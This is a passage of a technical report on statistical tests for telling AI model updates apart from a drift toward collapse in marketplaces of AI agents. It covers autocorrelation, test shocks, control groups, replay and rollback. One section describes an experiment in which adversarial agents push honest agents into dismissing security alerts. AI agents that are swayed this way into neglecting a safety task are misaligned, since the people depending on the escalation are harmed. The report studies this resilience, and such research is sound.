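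When a model scores the agents' output, as GPT-4o did in Liu's study, updating that model changes the measurement. If a provider updates the agents and the scoring model on the same day, both effects appear in the record at once. Unlike a forest, the agents' output can be stored, so the analyst can isolate the effect on the measurement by scoring the same week of output with the old and new scoring models, provided the old one is still available.

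Averaging over many agents or marketplaces strengthens whatever they share, as with satellite data, so the advice to average the series first can backfire when they share an update. Suppose an update raises the average share by 1 point, or half a standard deviation, in all 1,000 marketplaces. AC1 peaks at 0.53 in each marketplace, and so does the average of the 1,000 AC1 values. Averaging the shares first, with the same correlation of 0.05 between marketplaces, shrinks the variance of the ordinary fluctuations from 4 to about 0.2 but leaves the shift at full size, so AC1 peaks at 0.78. The satellite studies hardly had to deal with shifts of this kind, because VODCA's producers remove most of them by matching the distributions of the different satellites' data before joining them.

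For the same reason, the correlation between AC1 and variance cannot rule out a model update. Opposite movement suggests a change in independent measurement noise, but a level step raises both indicators, as the table of signatures showed. For a step of two standard deviations, their correlation is about 0.98 over the hump, which the satellite rule would count as evidence that the rise is genuine.

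Some changes in measurement also raise both AC1 and variance. Rietkerk and colleagues simulated random noise around an average that stays flat and then climbs, and recorded only the values above a threshold. Both indicators rose significantly, although there was no critical slowing down. Their real example is the ice-core melt record, which shows no melting until the temperature passes the melting point.

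A scoring model with a pass mark could have the same effect on records of agents. Suppose the log records how far each score exceeds the pass mark, and zero for any score below it. The true scores have a constant variance and an AC1 of 0.50, but their average is one standard deviation below the mark, so the logged series has an AC1 of only 0.31 and about 7% of the true variance. If an update raises the average to three standard deviations above the mark, the logged AC1 rises to 0.50 and the logged variance becomes nearly fifteen times as large. The agents still recover from disturbances as fast as before. Unlike the hump, these increases last as long as the scores stay high.

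## Tests that need only the recorded series and the update dates

Often an analyst has only the recorded series and a list of release dates. In the hypothetical marketplace, these are three weeks of hourly shares and one update, on the tenth day. AC1 is still 0.75 on day 21, too long after the update for a shift in the average to explain it. Either the update made a lasting change in one step, or some parameter has been drifting towards a bifurcation. The tests below range from inspecting a chart to fitting and simulating models, and the later ones need more data and more assumptions.

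### The raw series around the update

The analyst first plots the share itself, marks every update date on it, and compares the average before and after each date. Hourly values are correlated, so a day of them carries less information than 24 separate measurements. The standard error of an average of n values, which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also use, is

√( variance · (1 + φ) / ((1 − φ) · n) )

With φ = 0.50, 24 hourly values estimate the mean only as precisely as eight independent values would. With a variance of 4, the standard error is 0.71 points for one day's average and 1.0 for the difference between two days. A 4-point jump is obvious after one day, but a 1-point shift needs four days on each side to reach two standard errors. An analyst who treats the hours as independent gets a standard error of 0.58 for the difference instead of 1.0 and will see shifts that did not happen.

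The update date has to come from the provider's records, not from the chart. Even a stable three-week record has 20 day-to-day changes in the average, and the largest is typically about 2 points, so anyone who looks for a jump will find one.

A clear jump on the update date shows that the update moved the average and that the resulting hump in the indicators is a false alarm. But an update can change the recovery rate with or without a jump, so the chart alone cannot rule out such a change. A staggered rollout can also spread the shift in the average over so many days that no single date stands out.

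### Halving the window

A false hump lasts less time when the window is shorter, but its height stays the same. With seven-day windows, a shift in the average on day 10 distorts the indicators until day 17. With 84-hour windows, the distortion ends in the middle of day 14. The ramp that follows a lasting change in the recovery rate shortens in the same way. A drift still under way keeps raising the indicators up to the last day, whatever the window length.

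The analyst draws the curves for both window lengths on one chart. If the point where the rise ends moves with the window length, something abrupt started the rise.

The shorter window makes each value noisier. For a true AC1 of 0.50, the standard error goes from 0.067 to 0.094, which may make it unclear where the curve stops rising. Boettiger and Hastings note that an excursion caused by a chance run of pushes in one direction raises variance and AC1 if it fills a significant part of the window. An excursion that lasts a day fills a seventh of the long window but two sevenths of the short one, so halving the window can make the chance rise larger. The rise also becomes shorter, just as an update's hump does, so the test can't tell the two apart if the chance rise begins near an update.

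If the provider releases a version every week, every seven-day window contains an update and the humps merge. Only a window shorter than the gap between releases can show an undisturbed stretch.

### Placebo dates

A rise after an update means little until the analyst knows how often the same rise appears when nothing has changed. The analyst can check by running one fixed calculation, such as AC1 in the week after a date minus AC1 in the week before, on the update in question, on earlier updates, and on placebo dates with no change. In theory, this difference has a standard error of 0.094 in a stable population with φ = 0.50, so a rise of 0.25 would be very unusual. The theory leaves out the holidays, promotions and weekly rhythms in real records, but the placebo dates include them if those dates fall on the same weekdays and at the same hours as the real updates.

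If the rise at the update exceeds the rises at all 19 placebo dates, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20. When a new version arrives every six weeks, each version covers three separate two-week periods, so 19 placebo dates require seven versions, or 42 weeks of data.

The pattern across dates is often more informative than the single comparison. Rises caused by updates appear at update dates but not at placebo dates, whereas a drifting parameter tends to raise AC1 a little at both. The test can also detect the sawtooth described earlier, which looks flat in a 28-day moving window. If φ climbs from 0.50 to 0.70 before each reset, the week-to-week comparison gives an average rise of about 0.05 at the midpoint between updates and a fall of about 0.14 at each update. Over five updates, the average fall is more than three standard errors from zero.

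Earlier updates are weak evidence about the latest one because the provider changes something different each time, so a sixth update may change AC1 even if the first five did not. Placebo dates also can't separate the effect of an update from the effect of an event that always accompanies it, such as a marketplace revising its ranking rules whenever its agents change models.

### Estimates by segment

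No window that spans an update can give a clean estimate of the variance or AC1, so the analyst cuts the record at each update, subtracts each segment's average, and computes both statistics within each segment.

The first values of a segment may need to be dropped, because after an update moves the stable state, the population takes time to reach it. After n observations, a fraction φⁿ of the original distance to the new state remains. With φ = 0.50, 3% remains after five observations. With φ = 0.75, 24% remains after five, and it takes 12 to get down to 3%. With φ = 0.95, it takes 68. The number to drop therefore depends on the recovery rate that the analyst is trying to measure, and it is safer to drop too many than too few. Slow adjustments, such as operators rewriting their prompts, can continue for weeks, and dropping a reasonable number of early values does not remove their effect.

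The closest published test of this approach is by Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring resilience in bursts*. They wanted to spare patients and field workers from collecting long unbroken records. They simulated grazed vegetation for 8,000 days while the grazing rate rose towards a fold. From each simulation they kept only 1,000 daily values, divided into two to eight short bursts. They computed variance and AC1 within each burst and used the median slope between all pairs of bursts as the trend. To judge significance, they fitted an autoregressive model to each burst and generated artificial bursts from it.

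A moving window over 1,000 consecutive days at the end of the record did worse, because it covered only a small part of the approach. Splitting the 1,000 values into eight bursts instead of two lowered the share of approaches detected by 8% for variance and 12% for AC1, but hardly changed the false alarms. Performance also fell when the simulation had a regular cycle that the bursts ignored, so marketplace segments should contain whole weeks.

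In those simulations the grazing rate changed smoothly, and the bursts were samples from one continuous history. When model updates separate the segments, a rise from one segment to the next could equally come from a drift or from a series of updates that each slowed recovery. To tell which, the analyst has to look for a trend within a segment, where the model is constant and only a drift can produce one.

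Suppose the marketplace analyst excludes the day after the update and finds an AC1 of 0.50 in the ten days before it and 0.75 in the ten days that remain. The difference is 3.6 standard errors, so AC1 did change. The analyst then splits the later segment in half. If the update changed φ once, both halves should have an AC1 of 0.75. Under the steady drift towards a fold considered at the start, they would have about 0.67 and 0.78. The 0.11 difference has a standard error of 0.09, so the analyst cannot tell which explanation is right.

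Short records also give AC1 estimates that are too low. When the analyst subtracts an estimated average, the estimate is low by approximately (1 + 3φ)/n, where φ is the true AC1 and n is the number of observations. With φ = 0.75, the error is about 0.07 for two days of hourly data and 0.003 for six weeks. The newest version usually has the least data, so it tends to look more stable than it is.

### A regression with a column for the step

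Analyzing each segment of the record separately ignores what the segments have in common. For example, demand in the marketplace may follow the same daily cycle under every version, and a single estimate of that cycle from the whole record would be better than a separate one for each segment. *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (Smith, Morr and colleagues, 2026) provides a regression that can make this single estimate and that directly measures how fast the share returns to its stable value.

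For each pair of neighbouring observations, the analyst computes the change per unit of time and regresses it on the value at the start of the pair:

(x_{i+1} − x_i)/(t_{i+1} − t_i) = −λ_d · x_i + m(t_i) + ε_i

The slope, with its sign reversed, is λ_d, the recovery rate per sampling step. The term m(t) describes where the stable state is and how it moves, and ε is noise. The last step converts λ_d to the continuous rate used elsewhere here, with Δt for the time between observations:

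λ = −ln(1 − λ_d · Δt)/Δt

In the marketplace before the update, φ is 0.50 and the average is 30%. A share of 34% falls by 2 points on average over the next hour and a share of 26% rises by 2, so the slope is −0.5 and λ_d is 0.5. The conversion gives λ = 0.693 per hour, as expected for φ = 0.50. The constant in the regression is 0.5 × 30 = 15.

The analyst chooses the form of m(t) by adding columns to the regression. Smith and colleagues use sines and cosines for seasonal cycles, and a linear or quadratic term for slow trends. In a simulated system with a seasonal cycle, their estimate was closer to that of a control without a cycle than the estimates from three common methods that remove the cycle beforehand. The method also works with gaps and uneven sampling, because each pair of observations has its own time interval.

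None of their columns represents a step. Adding a column that is 0 before the update and 1 after it would follow the same logic, but they did not test this extension. Suppose the update raises the average share from 30% to 34% and leaves φ at 0.50. Without the step column, a regression on a week of data centred on the update gives a false λ_d of 0.25, which corresponds to an AC1 of 0.75. With the step column, the regression gives the correct λ_d of 0.5, and the new column's coefficient is 0.5 × 4 = 2, the recovery rate times the size of the jump.

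A linear column is a poor substitute for a step column. When the jump is in the middle of the window, a fitted straight line absorbs only three quarters of the variance the jump adds, which leaves an AC1 of 0.60. Adding a quadratic column doesn't help in this case, because a parabola centred on the middle of the window takes the same values on both sides, while the jump raises only one side.

Smith and colleagues found the same danger in their own data on a glacier that surged. When they left out the quadratic term for its accelerating flow, λ fell towards zero as the ice moved away from its earlier average speed. They acknowledge that such a fall might still be a useful precursor, but say it could not be called critical slowing down.

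If the share jumps at once, the pair of values on either side of the update is an outlier, and the analyst should leave it out. If the population instead moves to its new average at its normal recovery rate, the regression can use that movement as a recovery from a large disturbance. A second new column, the product of the step and x, allows λ to change at the update. The analyst can then use its coefficient and standard error to test whether the update changed the recovery rate. If every coefficient may change at the update, the estimates are the same as those from fitting each segment separately, so the advantage of a single regression comes from holding the shared cycle fixed.

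Like AC1, the regression can't distinguish slower recovery from longer-lasting disturbances. Measurement error also biases λ upwards, because the same error enters both the explanatory variable and, with the opposite sign, the change on the left-hand side. If the error has the same variance as the signal and φ is 0.70, λ comes out at about 1.05 per hour instead of 0.36. Sampling fewer agents after an update increases this error, so an analyst who did so would conclude that the new version had made the population more resilient. Smith and colleagues assume that the error is small compared with the real disturbances, and state that it would bias λ downwards, as error in an explanatory variable usually does.

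### Agreement between variance and AC1

Many analysts estimate the recovery rate twice, once from AC1 and once from the variance, and treat agreement between the two as a sign that the result is sound. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators*, show that it is not independent confirmation. The variance-based estimate needs the variance of the fresh noise, and analysts obtain that from the errors left after predicting each value from the previous one. Those errors depend on AC1. In a long record, the relation reduces to

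noise variance = total variance · (1 − AC1²)

which is the formula that the variance-based estimate inverts to find the recovery rate. It must therefore return the AC1 it started from.

In the marketplace window with a 4-point jump in its middle, the variance is 8 and AC1 is 0.75. The errors have a variance of 8 × 0.4375 = 3.5, and the variance-based estimate of φ is √(1 − 3.5/8) = 0.75. Both methods give a recovery rate of 0.288 per hour, but the true rate is 0.693 per hour.

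In shorter records the two estimates differ, mainly because the two calculations treat the first data point differently. With a week of hourly data and an AC1 of 0.50, moving only the first value from the average to two standard deviations away changes the variance-based estimate from 0.70 to 0.65 per hour. The later version of the study, *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*, found the same link in series of random values with no recovery.

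The variance provides separate information if the analyst estimates the noise variance from other data, such as the segment before the update. With the noise variance of 3 from that segment, a total variance of 8 implies φ = 0.79, which differs from the measured 0.75. This method again relies on comparing variance ratios, which takes about ten weeks of data per window to be reliable, and it assumes that the update did not change the noise variance.

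### Comparing fitted models

A moving-window statistic averages over time instead of over many copies of the same population. This is valid only if the population does not change within the window, and whether it changes is the question at issue. An alternative is to write each explanation as a model, fit all the models to the whole record, and compare how probable the data are under each. Boettiger and Hastings did this in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012).

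The test compared two models, both fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In the first, the system fluctuates around a fixed stable state with a constant recovery rate. In the second, it follows the fold equation while the parameter moves steadily towards the bifurcation. The measure of how much better the second model fits was the deviance, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood.

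A deviance is hard to interpret on its own, because the more flexible model always fits at least as well. So they simulated 500 series from each fitted model, refitted both models to every series, and obtained one distribution of the deviance for stable systems and one for systems approaching a transition. The more these distributions overlap, the less reliably the data can distinguish the two cases. They reject the usual shortcut, information criteria such as AIC, because error rates can't be obtained from a single score. AIC favoured an approaching transition in all three of their data sets, although the error rates differed greatly between them.

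The table gives the share of systems approaching a bifurcation that each method detected at a false-alarm rate of 5% among stable systems. The variance method computes the variance in windows half as long as the record and measures its trend with Kendall's τ.

| Data set | Observations | Caught by the variance trend | Caught by the likelihood comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated over-exploited population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
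| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core before a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

The variance trend did no better than chance on the water fleas and the ice core. When Boettiger and Hastings instead fixed the detection rate and compared false alarm rates, the likelihood comparison did slightly worse than variance on the simulated population (55% against 49%), though far better on the other two. They describe these results as a best case, because the simulated series come from the same equations that the methods assume.

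Their pair of models is not enough for agents. If the record contains an update and neither model allows for one, the approaching model will often win simply because it is the only one in which anything changes. The analyst needs four models:

- constant, with one average, one recovery rate and one noise level throughout
- step, in which all three may change on the update date and are constant otherwise
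- gradual approach, in which the parameter a moves steadily towards the fold
- both, with a step on the update date and a drift as well

Adding the step models is another extension of the published method. The date of the step should be fixed in advance, because a step with a freely chosen date can always be made to fit some stretch of the data well.

The marketplace record could distinguish a step from a gradual approach in roughly 70% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate, and in somewhat fewer in practice because the analyst must estimate the parameters. This estimate assumes that φ went from 0.50 to 0.75 on the tenth day. For each hour, the expected deviance between two models that differ only in φ is the squared difference in φ divided by 1 − φ². Over the three weeks, the best-fitting steady drift differs from the step by an expected deviance of about 5, close to the 5.1 for the simulated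 population of Boettiger and Hastings. These figures are rough, and the analyst should replace them with simulations from the fitted models. Waiting would settle the matter, since a population drifting at that pace would tip within days.

The fold equation in the gradual model also requires the average share to move along with the recovery rate λ, which the step model does not, so a falling λ with a steady share is evidence against a fold. But how far the share should have moved depends on how far 30% is from the point of collapse, which the analyst does not know.

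*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) compares curves fitted to the variance, without modelling the population. Near a bifurcation, variance grows without limit, following a power law. As each new variance estimate arrives, the method fits both a straight line and a power-law curve to all estimates so far. It raises an alarm when the AIC, corrected for small samples, is at least 10 points lower for the power law three times in a row. In simulations, the method detected 93% to 100% of approaching bifurcations. It raised no alarm in 100 runs where the variance rose in a straight line without a bifurcation, or in 100 runs of a grazing model that declines smoothly.

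Masuda did not test a jump, which is probably a serious problem for this method. Suppose the marketplace analyst has 20 daily variance estimates of 4, and an update then shifts the average by 4 points. The next three estimates, from seven-day windows, are about 6.0, 7.3 and 7.9. A line fits 20 flat values and a sudden rise badly, while a power law can stay flat and then rise steeply. The sum of squared errors is about 18 for the line and less than 4 for the power law, which favours the power law by nearly 30 points. Ignoring sampling noise, the method would raise a false alarm three days after the update. Computing the variance inside segments avoids this, but if the update also made the disturbances larger, the variance still jumps between segments and can mislead the method in the same way.

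An analyst can estimate how often this would happen by simulating from fitted models, as Boettiger and Hastings do. The simulated series would need to include the known update dates.

### How much data the tests need

The standard error of AC1 from n observations is √((1 − φ²)/n). For the difference between two segments of equal length to reach two standard errors, each needs

n = 4 · (2 − φ₁² − φ₂²)/(φ₁ − φ₂)²

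Separating φ = 0.50 from 0.60 takes about 560 observations per segment. The table gives other cases and the share of the distance to a fold that the population would have covered by then.

| AC1 in the later segment, from 0.50 before | Observations needed per segment | Days of hourly data per segment | Distance to the fold already covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2,320 | 97 | 26% |
| 0.60 | 560 | 23 | 46% |
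| 0.65 | 240 | 10 | 61% |
| 0.70 | 130 | 5 | 74% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 3 | 83% |

These figures are minimums, because when the true difference equals two standard errors, the estimated difference falls below that threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of reaching it, you need about twice as much data, or 45 days per segment to separate 0.50 from 0.60.

Recording more often looks like an easy remedy. It helps when the sampling interval is about as long as the recovery itself, but not when recovery is slow. For a slowly recovering population, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formulas imply that

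relative standard error of λ = √(2/(λT))

where T is the length of the segment. The sampling interval has dropped out, and only λT remains, which is the number of recovery times that the segment contains. Readings a minute apart in a population that takes a day to recover are nearly copies of one another.

*Evaluating the performance of multivariate indicators of resilience loss* found that coarse sampling weakens the indicators based on autocorrelation but not those based on variance. If the marketplace analyst kept only one value a day, AC1 would be about 0.001 even with an hourly φ of 0.75, and it would not reveal any change in recovery.

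Many populations of agents may recover over days, for instance if a disturbance stays in the agents' memories until newer records replace it. Suppose λ is 1 per day and the provider releases a version every six weeks. Then λT is 42 and the relative standard error of λ is 22%. If the next version halves λ to 0.5 per day, the two estimates have standard errors of 0.22 and 0.15 per day. The difference of 0.5 is only 1.9 times its standard error, although under the fold equation the population is now a quarter as far from the bifurcation as before.

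Reaching two standard errors would take 48 days per version, and an 80% chance of reaching them would take about 94 days. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's rule is stricter because it adds the two standard errors instead of combining them as independent errors, and it requires about three months. On a six-week release schedule, the provider would replace each version before the analyst had enough data to judge it.

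## Control groups, test shocks and rollbacks

When the record doesn't show whether an update or a drift raised AC1, someone who controls the agents or the marketplace can gather new evidence by keeping some agents on the old version, disturbing the population on purpose, simulating it under both versions, or restoring the old version.

### Updated agents and pinned agents

Suppose the operator runs two separate marketplaces. One moves to the new version on day 10, and the other stays on a pinned version. Over the ten days before the update, AC1 is 0.50 in both. Over the last ten days, it is 0.75 in the updated marketplace and 0.52 in the pinned one, a rise of 0.25 with the update and 0.02 without it. The difference of 0.23 has a standard error of 0.105, so it is 2.2 standard errors from zero. A drift that affected both marketplaces would have raised AC1 in both.

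Much of that uncertainty comes from the data before the update. If the operator has many marketplaces and chooses at random which ones to update, the two groups start out alike on average, so the analyst can leave out the earlier data and compare the groups' values after the update. With the same amount of data, the gap would then be 3.3 standard errors.

A pinned group lasts only until the provider retires the old version. After a provider-wide change, no agents on that provider's models remain on the old version, so the control group has to come from another provider, and its agents will differ from the start. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) finds that Gemini's strategies for serving the group were less cooperative than Claude's and GPT's in all three games studied. The analyst should therefore compare changes in AC1 rather than levels, although this loses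 precision as just described, and check that the other provider released nothing in the same weeks.

A staggered rollout provides a temporary control if whole marketplaces switch on different dates. Suppose three groups of marketplaces switch on days 10, 17 and 24. If the update raises AC1, AC1 rises in each group after that group's switch date, whereas a shared drift raises it in all three groups at once. No control is left after day 24 because every group has switched.

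### Controls that interact with updated agents

If pinned and updated agents trade in the same marketplace, the update also affects the pinned agents, because they respond to prices and sales that the updated agents help to set. In a simple model, a group's deviation from its average share each hour is a fraction c of the whole marketplace's deviation in the previous hour, plus a disturbance that hits everyone. Suppose c is 0.50 for the old version and 0.75 for the new one. If each version runs half the agents, the marketplace keeps 0.625 of a disturbance from one hour to the next, and the lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) is 0.69 for the updated group and 0.54 for the pinned group. The gap between the groups is 0.15, but moving everyone to the new version would raise AC1 by 0.25. An analyst who used the gap to measure the update's effect would therefore underestimate it by about 40%.

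In a mixed group, one newcomer can strongly affect the other agents' payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which agents pay into a common fund to avert a shared loss. Agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite earned 20.00 points each among themselves but 13.96 when one agent on Qwen3-235B was in the group. With one agent on GPT-5.6 Luna, they still earned 20.00. A payoff can fall because the newcomer contributes less, even if the other agents act as before. For an analyst who records market outcomes, the control is contaminated whether or not the other agents change their behavior. Assigning model versions to whole marketplaces that don't trade with each other avoids this problem.

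### Test shocks

A test shock is a small disturbance that the operator applies deliberately. The analyst then times how long the population takes to return. If half of the deviation is gone after a time h, the recovery rate is

λ = ln 2 / h

In the marketplace, the operator could hide the product from 13% of the agents for one hour, which would lower its share by about 4 points. An hour later, the share would still be about 2 points low if φ = 0.50 and about 3 points low if φ = 0.75.

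Suppose the agents in a faster marketplace trade every minute, and three weekly tests of the same model version give half-lives of 10, 13 and 18 minutes. The recovery rate has fallen from 0.069 to 0.053 and then to 0.039 per minute. Because the model did not change, this is critical slowing down. Under the fold equation, the population has covered 41% of the distance to the bifurcation by the second test and 69% by the third. At that pace, it would get there in about another week. If the half-life was instead 10 minutes before an update and 18 minutes in each of three tests after it, the update caused a recovery step.

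Test shocks can also distinguish slower recovery from longer-lasting disturbances, because the operator decides how long each shock lasts. The record alone cannot distinguish them. If longer promotions raise AC1 to 0.75 while φ stays at 0.50, the half-life calculated from AC1 is 2.4 hours, but the effect of a test shock halves in one hour.

However, the method does not save time. A shock has to stand out from ordinary fluctuations, and one of 4 points, or two standard deviations, gives only as much information about φ as five hours of normal trading. Estimating φ = 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.125 takes nine such shocks, or three days at one every eight hours.

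### How well measured recovery works

The best evidence comes from laboratory organisms. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen et al. (2012) grew cyanobacteria that collapse when the light becomes too strong. Over a wide range of light levels, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances as the light approached the critical level, and lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) rose. Random variation made the timing of the collapse impossible to predict, so they suggest using recovery rates to rank systems from resilient to fragile. *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) also reports directly observed slowing in a laboratory ecosystem.

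*Network resilience* (2020), a review, notes that a small enough test shock carries no risk of tipping a system, but that such tests are impractical for most natural systems. Marketplace operators can test more easily because they control what agents see. The closest test with AI agents is in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026). Twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and each remembered its last five interactions. Magistrali and Shani replaced six agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert, then replaced the adversaries with new honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds. In both cases, the average dismissal rate returned close to its original level within 30 rounds.

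The population initially recovered faster than the researchers' model forecast, and a repeat of the experiment did not settle whether the recovery lasted. In another set of runs, the adversaries stayed until at least 75% of the honest agents had dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row, a state the researchers call capture. All 12 populations left that state within nine rounds of the intervention. All four populations whose adversaries were removed but not replaced relapsed between rounds 48 and 56. The other populations did not relapse, but the researchers watched them only until round 55 or 60.

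In the same experiments, variance and AC1 gave almost no warning of capture. When the researchers compared windows shortly before a capture with other windows, the indicators correctly distinguished them about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, variance gave a warning before only one of 18 captures. The theory predicts this if, as the fitted model implies, the population has only one stable state and captures are chance fluctuations across a threshold.

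*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) finds that groups of people recovered from disruptions better than groups of language-model agents, and that exchanging messages helped the agents recover.

### When a test does harm

Repeated test shocks can themselves slow a population's recovery. In *Phytoplankton responses to repeated pulse perturbations*, researchers disturbed tanks of algae several times while adding nutrients to some of them. Recovery worsened significantly with each disturbance, and some tanks did not recover after the third. The nutrients, the slow change under study, had no significant effect on recovery. These disturbances were large, but agents that remember past shocks could also respond differently to later ones. Running the same schedule of shocks in a pinned marketplace would show whether the shocks are slowing recovery.

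A strong shock can also cause the collapse it is meant to predict. In *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances*, van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues (2017) call timing the recovery directly the most reliable way to detect slowing. They removed all vegetation from 1% or 5% of the area of simulated landscapes. Recovery slowed as the landscape neared collapse, but close to the threshold the 5% gap could spread until the whole landscape collapsed, even before the bifurcation. For agents, it is safer to start with a weak shock in one marketplace and strengthen it only after a full recovery. The safe size can differ greatly between populations, as it did in *Human Values Matter*.

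### Replay

In a replay, the analyst uses a simulated copy of the population, so no real trades are at risk. The analyst runs the copy under the old model version and again under the new one, with the same prompts, prices and starting memories. For each version, the analyst starts runs from different shares to see where the population settles, and applies a test shock in each run to measure the recovery rate.

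*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses a formula that can summarize the result. An agent joins the majority among its peers with probability ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where m is the majority's lead, from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the agent follows others. Near an even split, each round multiplies the lead by β. If a replay gives β = 0.80 for the old version and 0.95 for the new one, a small lead halves in 3.1 rounds under the old version and 13.5 under the new one. Above β = 1, the even split is unstable and the agents converge on one option.

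In many models, β falls as the group grows, so a replay with 50 agents could converge on one option when the real marketplace of 4,000 would not. The paper's low-compute surrogate matched published critical group sizes only to an order of magnitude. The critical share of committed agents that Flint and colleagues measured also depends on population size.

A replay also needs the real pattern of contacts. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how agents in one large group respond to others sharing a post, then used this response to predict how far posts would spread on networks. Even on networks where every agent had the same number of contacts, between 6 and 12, the prediction error was between 0.16 and 0.66. These agents had far fewer contacts than the members of the large group, and seeing one of six contacts share a post is different from seeing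 one sharer in a large crowd.

Data from interacting agents give better forecasts than tests of one agent. Magistrali and Shani overestimated the rate of dismissal in an honest population by 0.18 when they tested a single agent. When they measured how agents responded to one another in ordinary operation, their forecasts for three attack sizes were within 0.008 of the result. Their forecasts for populations of up to 48 agents were within 0.05, but consistently too high.

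*Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted rules for how each agent changes its answer and tested them on 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rules predicted the next answer with about 80% accuracy, counting each type of answer equally. But recovery depends on many rounds, and small errors in each step can accumulate over them.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that social simulations with language models are still unreliable. Those assessments concern models that stand in for people. A replay of AI agents runs the actual model, so the warning applies mainly to the simulated users who instruct the agents. A replay is good evidence that two versions differ and in which direction, but weaker evidence of how close the deployed marketplace is to a bifurcation.

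### Rollback and hysteresis

If restoring the old version brings the indicators back to their earlier values, the update caused the rise. The analyst should again compare separate segments. The operator should also choose at random which marketplaces to roll back, because choosing those with a high AC1 can make a useless rollback look effective.

If the indicators do not return, the update may still have caused the change. The population may have moved to another stable state that undoing the change does not reverse. This is hysteresis, in which the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. A version of the fold equation with two stable states shows how it works:

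dx/dt = a + x − x³

When a is between −0.385 and 0.385, there are two stable states, one high and one low. Suppose a is 0.2 and the population is in the high state, at x = 1.09. An update moves a to −0.5, the high state disappears, and x falls to −1.19. Rolling back restores a = 0.2, but x rises only to −0.88, the low state for that value. To return to the high state, a would have to exceed 0.385, and the old version only brings it to 0.2.

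The recovery rate here is 3x² − 1. It was 2.55 before the update, 3.26 after the collapse and 1.32 after the rollback. The test has to include the average share, because an analyst who looked only at the indicators would conclude that the collapse had made the population more resilient and that the rollback had harmed it.

*Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (2015) demonstrates hysteresis in cyanobacteria under strong light, whose recovery lagged when conditions improved. The cyanobacteria also adapted to the light, which let them avoid the extinction that theory predicted. The researchers warn that slow responses can make it hard to tell which state a population is in. In the model of social conventions in *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025), a committed minority above a critical size overturns a convention. Shrinking the minority afterwards does not bring the old convention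 back, because nobody is left to argue for it.

Reversing such a shift may take active effort. *Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents* (2026) simulates pairs of agents that stop giving priority to their joint tasks. None of these pairs recovered unless one partner kept trying alone for about three quarters of the agents' memory time.

A rollback can also fail because the cause was a drift, because the agents' memories still hold records from the new version, or because operators have rewritten their prompts to suit that version. Hysteresis is the likely explanation if the share has settled at a new level, while a drift is more likely if the half-life keeps lengthening.

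The speed of a rollback also matters. Using a model of cyanobacteria, van der Bolt and van Nes (2021, *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*) show that a fast change can trigger a collapse when the same change made slowly would not. The operator can limit this risk by rolling back one marketplace at a time, unless the share is already falling and only an immediate rollback can stop it.

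### From test results to a decision

The table combines these tests with the comparison of segments.

| Test results | Verdict | Interim action |
|---|---|---|
| The average jumps at the update. AC1 within segments and the half-life of test shocks do not change. | Update only | Keep trading and compute the indicators separately for each version |
| The half-life lengthens once, at the update, and then stays constant. Separate pinned marketplaces do not change. | Single real loss of resilience | Limit order sizes and roll back if possible. The change alone gives no date for a collapse. |
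| The half-life keeps lengthening within one version, in pinned marketplaces as well. | Gradual approach | Halt or sharply limit trading and look for the drifting condition. A rollback will probably not help. |
| The half-life lengthens at the update and keeps lengthening afterwards. | Both | Limit trading, roll back in stages and keep testing |
| The tests disagree or have too little data. | Undecided | Limit order sizes, run test shocks and set a date for the decision |

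The "both" row includes an update whose effects are still developing, for example because users keep rewriting their instructions. If the lengthening stops in the marketplaces that the operator rolled back, the update caused it.

Whether an action is worth its cost depends on the probability that the population is really approaching a bifurcation. When updates came every ten days, that probability was 41% for an alarm in the week after an update. Suppose a collapse costs 20 units and a real approach has a 50% chance of ending in collapse within three days. Halting for three days costs 3 units and prevents the collapse. Limiting order sizes costs 0.9 units and halves the chance of collapse. A round of tests during those three days detects a real approach 80% of the time and reports one 5% of the time when there is none. Nine shocks in one marketplace would be less accurate. The table gives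 the expected cost of each action over three days.

| State of knowledge | Probability of a real approach | Continue | Limit order sizes | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 41% | 4.1 | 2.95 | 3.0 |
| Tests find no lengthening | 13% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Tests find lengthening | 92% | 9.2 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

Before testing, limiting orders costs almost the same as halting trading, but the tests need trading to continue. The limit is therefore better for the first three days. After that, the better choice is either a return to normal or a halt, depending on the test results.

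The calculation works only if a collapse has a price. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose multiplying the probability of each failure by its cost when the harm has a defensible price. For other harms, the operator sets a maximum probability that applies however large the savings. They also propose counting the damage to everyone affected, including the marketplace's sellers and users. Suppose some agents buy medicines and the operator accepts at most a 1% chance of collapse over three days. Even after reassuring tests, the chance is about 6%, so the operator should halt or keep testing under much tighter limits. The framework is conceptual, and they did not test it on a deployed system.

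### Two proposals for handling updates

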